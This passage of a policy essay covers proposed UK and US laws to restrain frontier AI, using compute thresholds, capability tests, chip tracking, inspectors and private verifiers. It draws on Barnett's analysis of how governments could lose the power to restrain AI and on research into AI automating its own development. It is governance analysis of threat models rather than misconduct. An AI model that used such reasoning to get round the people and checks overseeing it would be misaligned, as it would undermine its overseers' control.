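Sobel chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) on 14 September, six days after he introduced his own bill. Committee members from several parties called for an AI bill that would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, and require prior approval for other systems with a high risk of harming human rights. They also wanted a single independent regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations in all. Prior approval is licensing, the third step on the scale. But the committee was mostly concerned with harms like discrimination and loss of privacy, so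 the regulator it proposed might pay little attention to a superintelligent system that complied with data protection law.

The Commons business committee addressed frontier AI more directly on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which identifies ten gaps in British law and recommends how to close each one. The missing measures include controls on training and on models that companies use internally, a requirement to prove safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. Together the two committees' proposals would give Britain a regulator able to pause a model or keep it off the market. The business committee also pointed out that firms in America and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, build most frontier models. Britain could bar such a model from the country but couldn't stop its developer from training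 it.

In the autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can buy licences for its training material, and one that doesn't is likely to face a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is very different from a prohibition. The government is also trying to fix the shortage of data centres.

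### Defining what is forbidden

A law that bans dangerous AI needs a test for which systems it covers. Lawmakers can base the test on what a system is able to do or on how much compute went into training it.

A capability test directly targets the abilities that make AI dangerous. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, the draft on which Sobel's bill is based, covers abilities such as hacking, which OpenAI's models demonstrated in July. It also covers the ability to independently obtain or control enough money to acquire staff or infrastructure. An automated trading program might meet that criterion, depending on how a court read "independently".

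The larger difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer may learn that it has built a forbidden system only after the system exists. A law could require tests at stages during training, but tests can miss abilities that better prompts or extra tools reveal months later.

Officials can apply a compute threshold before training begins, since a developer has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long. In a policy brief, ControlAI also proposes this kind of rule, which would require a licence for any data centre able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly what a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. A data centre just under that limit would have to run continuously for about 32 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so it poses no threat today.

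Legal limits on training compute become less effective as developers find more efficient ways to train. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to produce this year, and the law forbids training runs larger than that. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer could produce the same ability with a third as much next year and a ninth as much the year after, well under the limit. Estimates of the actual rate range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

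| Time since the law passed | Operations needed if they fall threefold a year | Operations needed if they fall sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| One year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

Even at the slow rate, after five years the unlicensed data centre in ControlAI's scheme could train such a system in about seven weeks. After a little over seven years, a single H100 could in theory do it in a year, though one chip lacks the memory to train a large model easily.

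Officials could lower the limit every year to keep up. After five years at the slow rate, it would be about 4 × 10²³ operations, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and would cover many universities and small firms that had raised no concern. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, lets officials adjust its 10²⁶ threshold only upwards, so lowering it would take another act of Congress. This may not matter much for a transparency law, since the leading companies keep using more compute and will stay above the threshold, but it matters for a ban, which also has to stop the developers behind them.

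The most workable design is probably one in which officials use compute to decide which developers to monitor, and capability to decide which models to stop. The FRONTIER Act already does this, although its test for stopping a model concerns imminent harm rather than superintelligence.

### How the power to restrain AI could disappear

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who helped write the proposal for a worldwide Halt, examines in *The Closing Window* (2026) how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He starts from a scheme in which states cap the size of training runs, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the cap useless. He then describes fifteen developments that could make the scheme fail and judges how hard each would be to undo. The table lists some of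 the main ones.

| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| AI chips spread to places that nobody tracks | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms reduce the compute needed | Almost impossible |
| Somebody trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on advanced AI | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
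| States refuse international inspection | Yes |

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If a dangerous model existed, officials would have to watch small groups of chips as well as giant data centres. Deleting the model wouldn't be enough, because developers make many copies during ordinary training. Even for the largest downloadable models, the weights (the numbers that make up a model) take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Nobody has a way to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone.

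His ratings are informed judgements, and he works for an organisation that wants AI development to stop. Still, the steps he recommends taking now would be useful to people with much milder aims. He wants governments to locate existing AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and fund research into monitoring what chips are doing. He also wants small customers to rent time on large data centres instead of buying chips, and chipmaking equipment to be kept out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. Developers would have to report capabilities and incidents, and employees who spoke out would get legal protection.

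None of this would slow AI today, and Barnett expects it to cost relatively little. But a chip that works only if it keeps reporting its location would alarm anyone who worries about governments controlling computing, and a university that had to rent every chip would depend on a few large companies.

The evidence on released models suggests that governments would have little time to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. The gap between closed and downloadable models was three months in December, according to Raschka, slightly shorter than the four months in a May estimate cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If the commerce secretary stopped a dangerous American model with a provisional order and then a final one, the two would last at most 135 days, or about four and a half months. By then, anyone might be able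 to download a similar model. The secretary could renew the order, but it would no longer keep the ability out of circulation.

It is harder to judge whether the released models are already dangerous in Barnett's sense, because he includes any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. A downloadable model three months behind might also do much of this work. But the three-month gap compares public models on benchmarks, and Anthropic may have been using stronger ones internally. Someone who downloaded the weights would also lack Anthropic's chips and staff.

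Governments can restrain AI more easily through chips, because a handful of factories still make nearly all the advanced ones, and new methods of making them have historically taken decades to mature. Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in a fairly small number of large data centres. But Barnett warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast, and that absolute numbers matter more than shares. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 200,000 would be twice the 100,000 he gives as his upper figure for training a frontier model. Their owners would still have to make scattered chips work together, which developers are steadily learning to do.

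A government that wants to keep the option of a cap can still count new chips as they leave the factory. It probably can't rely on recalling a model after release, so it should assess the model's danger before people can download it.

### Inspectors and what they can see

To enforce a law restraining AI development, a government would have to find out whether a training run broke it. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the strongest government testing body. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, far more than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both depend on developers for access to models. The business committee observed that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, or that anything will be done when it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee also warned that government can't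 manage AI safety without people who have the right skills, who are hard to recruit when companies can pay a leading researcher many times a civil servant's salary.

Giving the UK's AI Security Institute legal powers might make companies less open with it. Engineers who talk freely to a research partner may consult lawyers before talking to a regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. The institute could keep testing while another body holds the power to punish, just as countries separate air accident investigators from the regulators who license airlines.

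The FRONTIER Act would give much of the work to private verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends the use of private verifiers on the grounds that adequate safety tests don't exist yet and that a new industry would invent them faster than a government laboratory could. The small groups that do the best independent work now, such as METR and Apollo Research, depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

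But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and a verifier that reported problems too readily could lose customers. American aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 Max, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The bill tries to limit these conflicts of interest by having the government license the verifiers and requiring a yearly report to Congress on their independence. The secretary would still need enough in-house experts to recognize when a verifier was wrong.

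Inspectors based at a company see more than those who only visit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for AI companies. Inspecting an AI company would be harder than inspecting a reactor, because a reactor's designers know how it is supposed to behave. But an inspector with access to the company's records could at least tell how much compute a training run was using, whether it had stopped when the company said it had, and how much of the research was done by AI.

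### Preparing before an emergency

Chan and colleagues, who include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, give the strongest reason to build these powers early. They examine whether AI that improves AI could compress years of progress into months. Using one set of historical estimates, they calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, if nothing else held it back. They stress that this is very uncertain, because a shortage of compute for experiments might slow everything down. But if progress did become that fast, a government that had waited for proof would be drafting its law while AI advanced as much every five weeks as it now does in a year.

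They therefore want officials to prepare measures in advance and use them as evidence arrives. Companies would report how much of their research AI carries out and how fast their methods are improving. Officials would work out with data centre operators how to pause particular kinds of automated research. Legislators could also set conditions for continuing, such as adequate monitoring of automated work or a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Such a limit would count as restraint even though it would leave most AI development alone.

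A legislature can pass a dormant power of this kind more easily than a pause, since nobody loses money on the day it becomes law. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use badly written rules to slow every company except a favourite. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates, court review and reports to Congress would make such abuse harder, but they would also give a company that wanted to keep training several chances to argue that the emergency was over.
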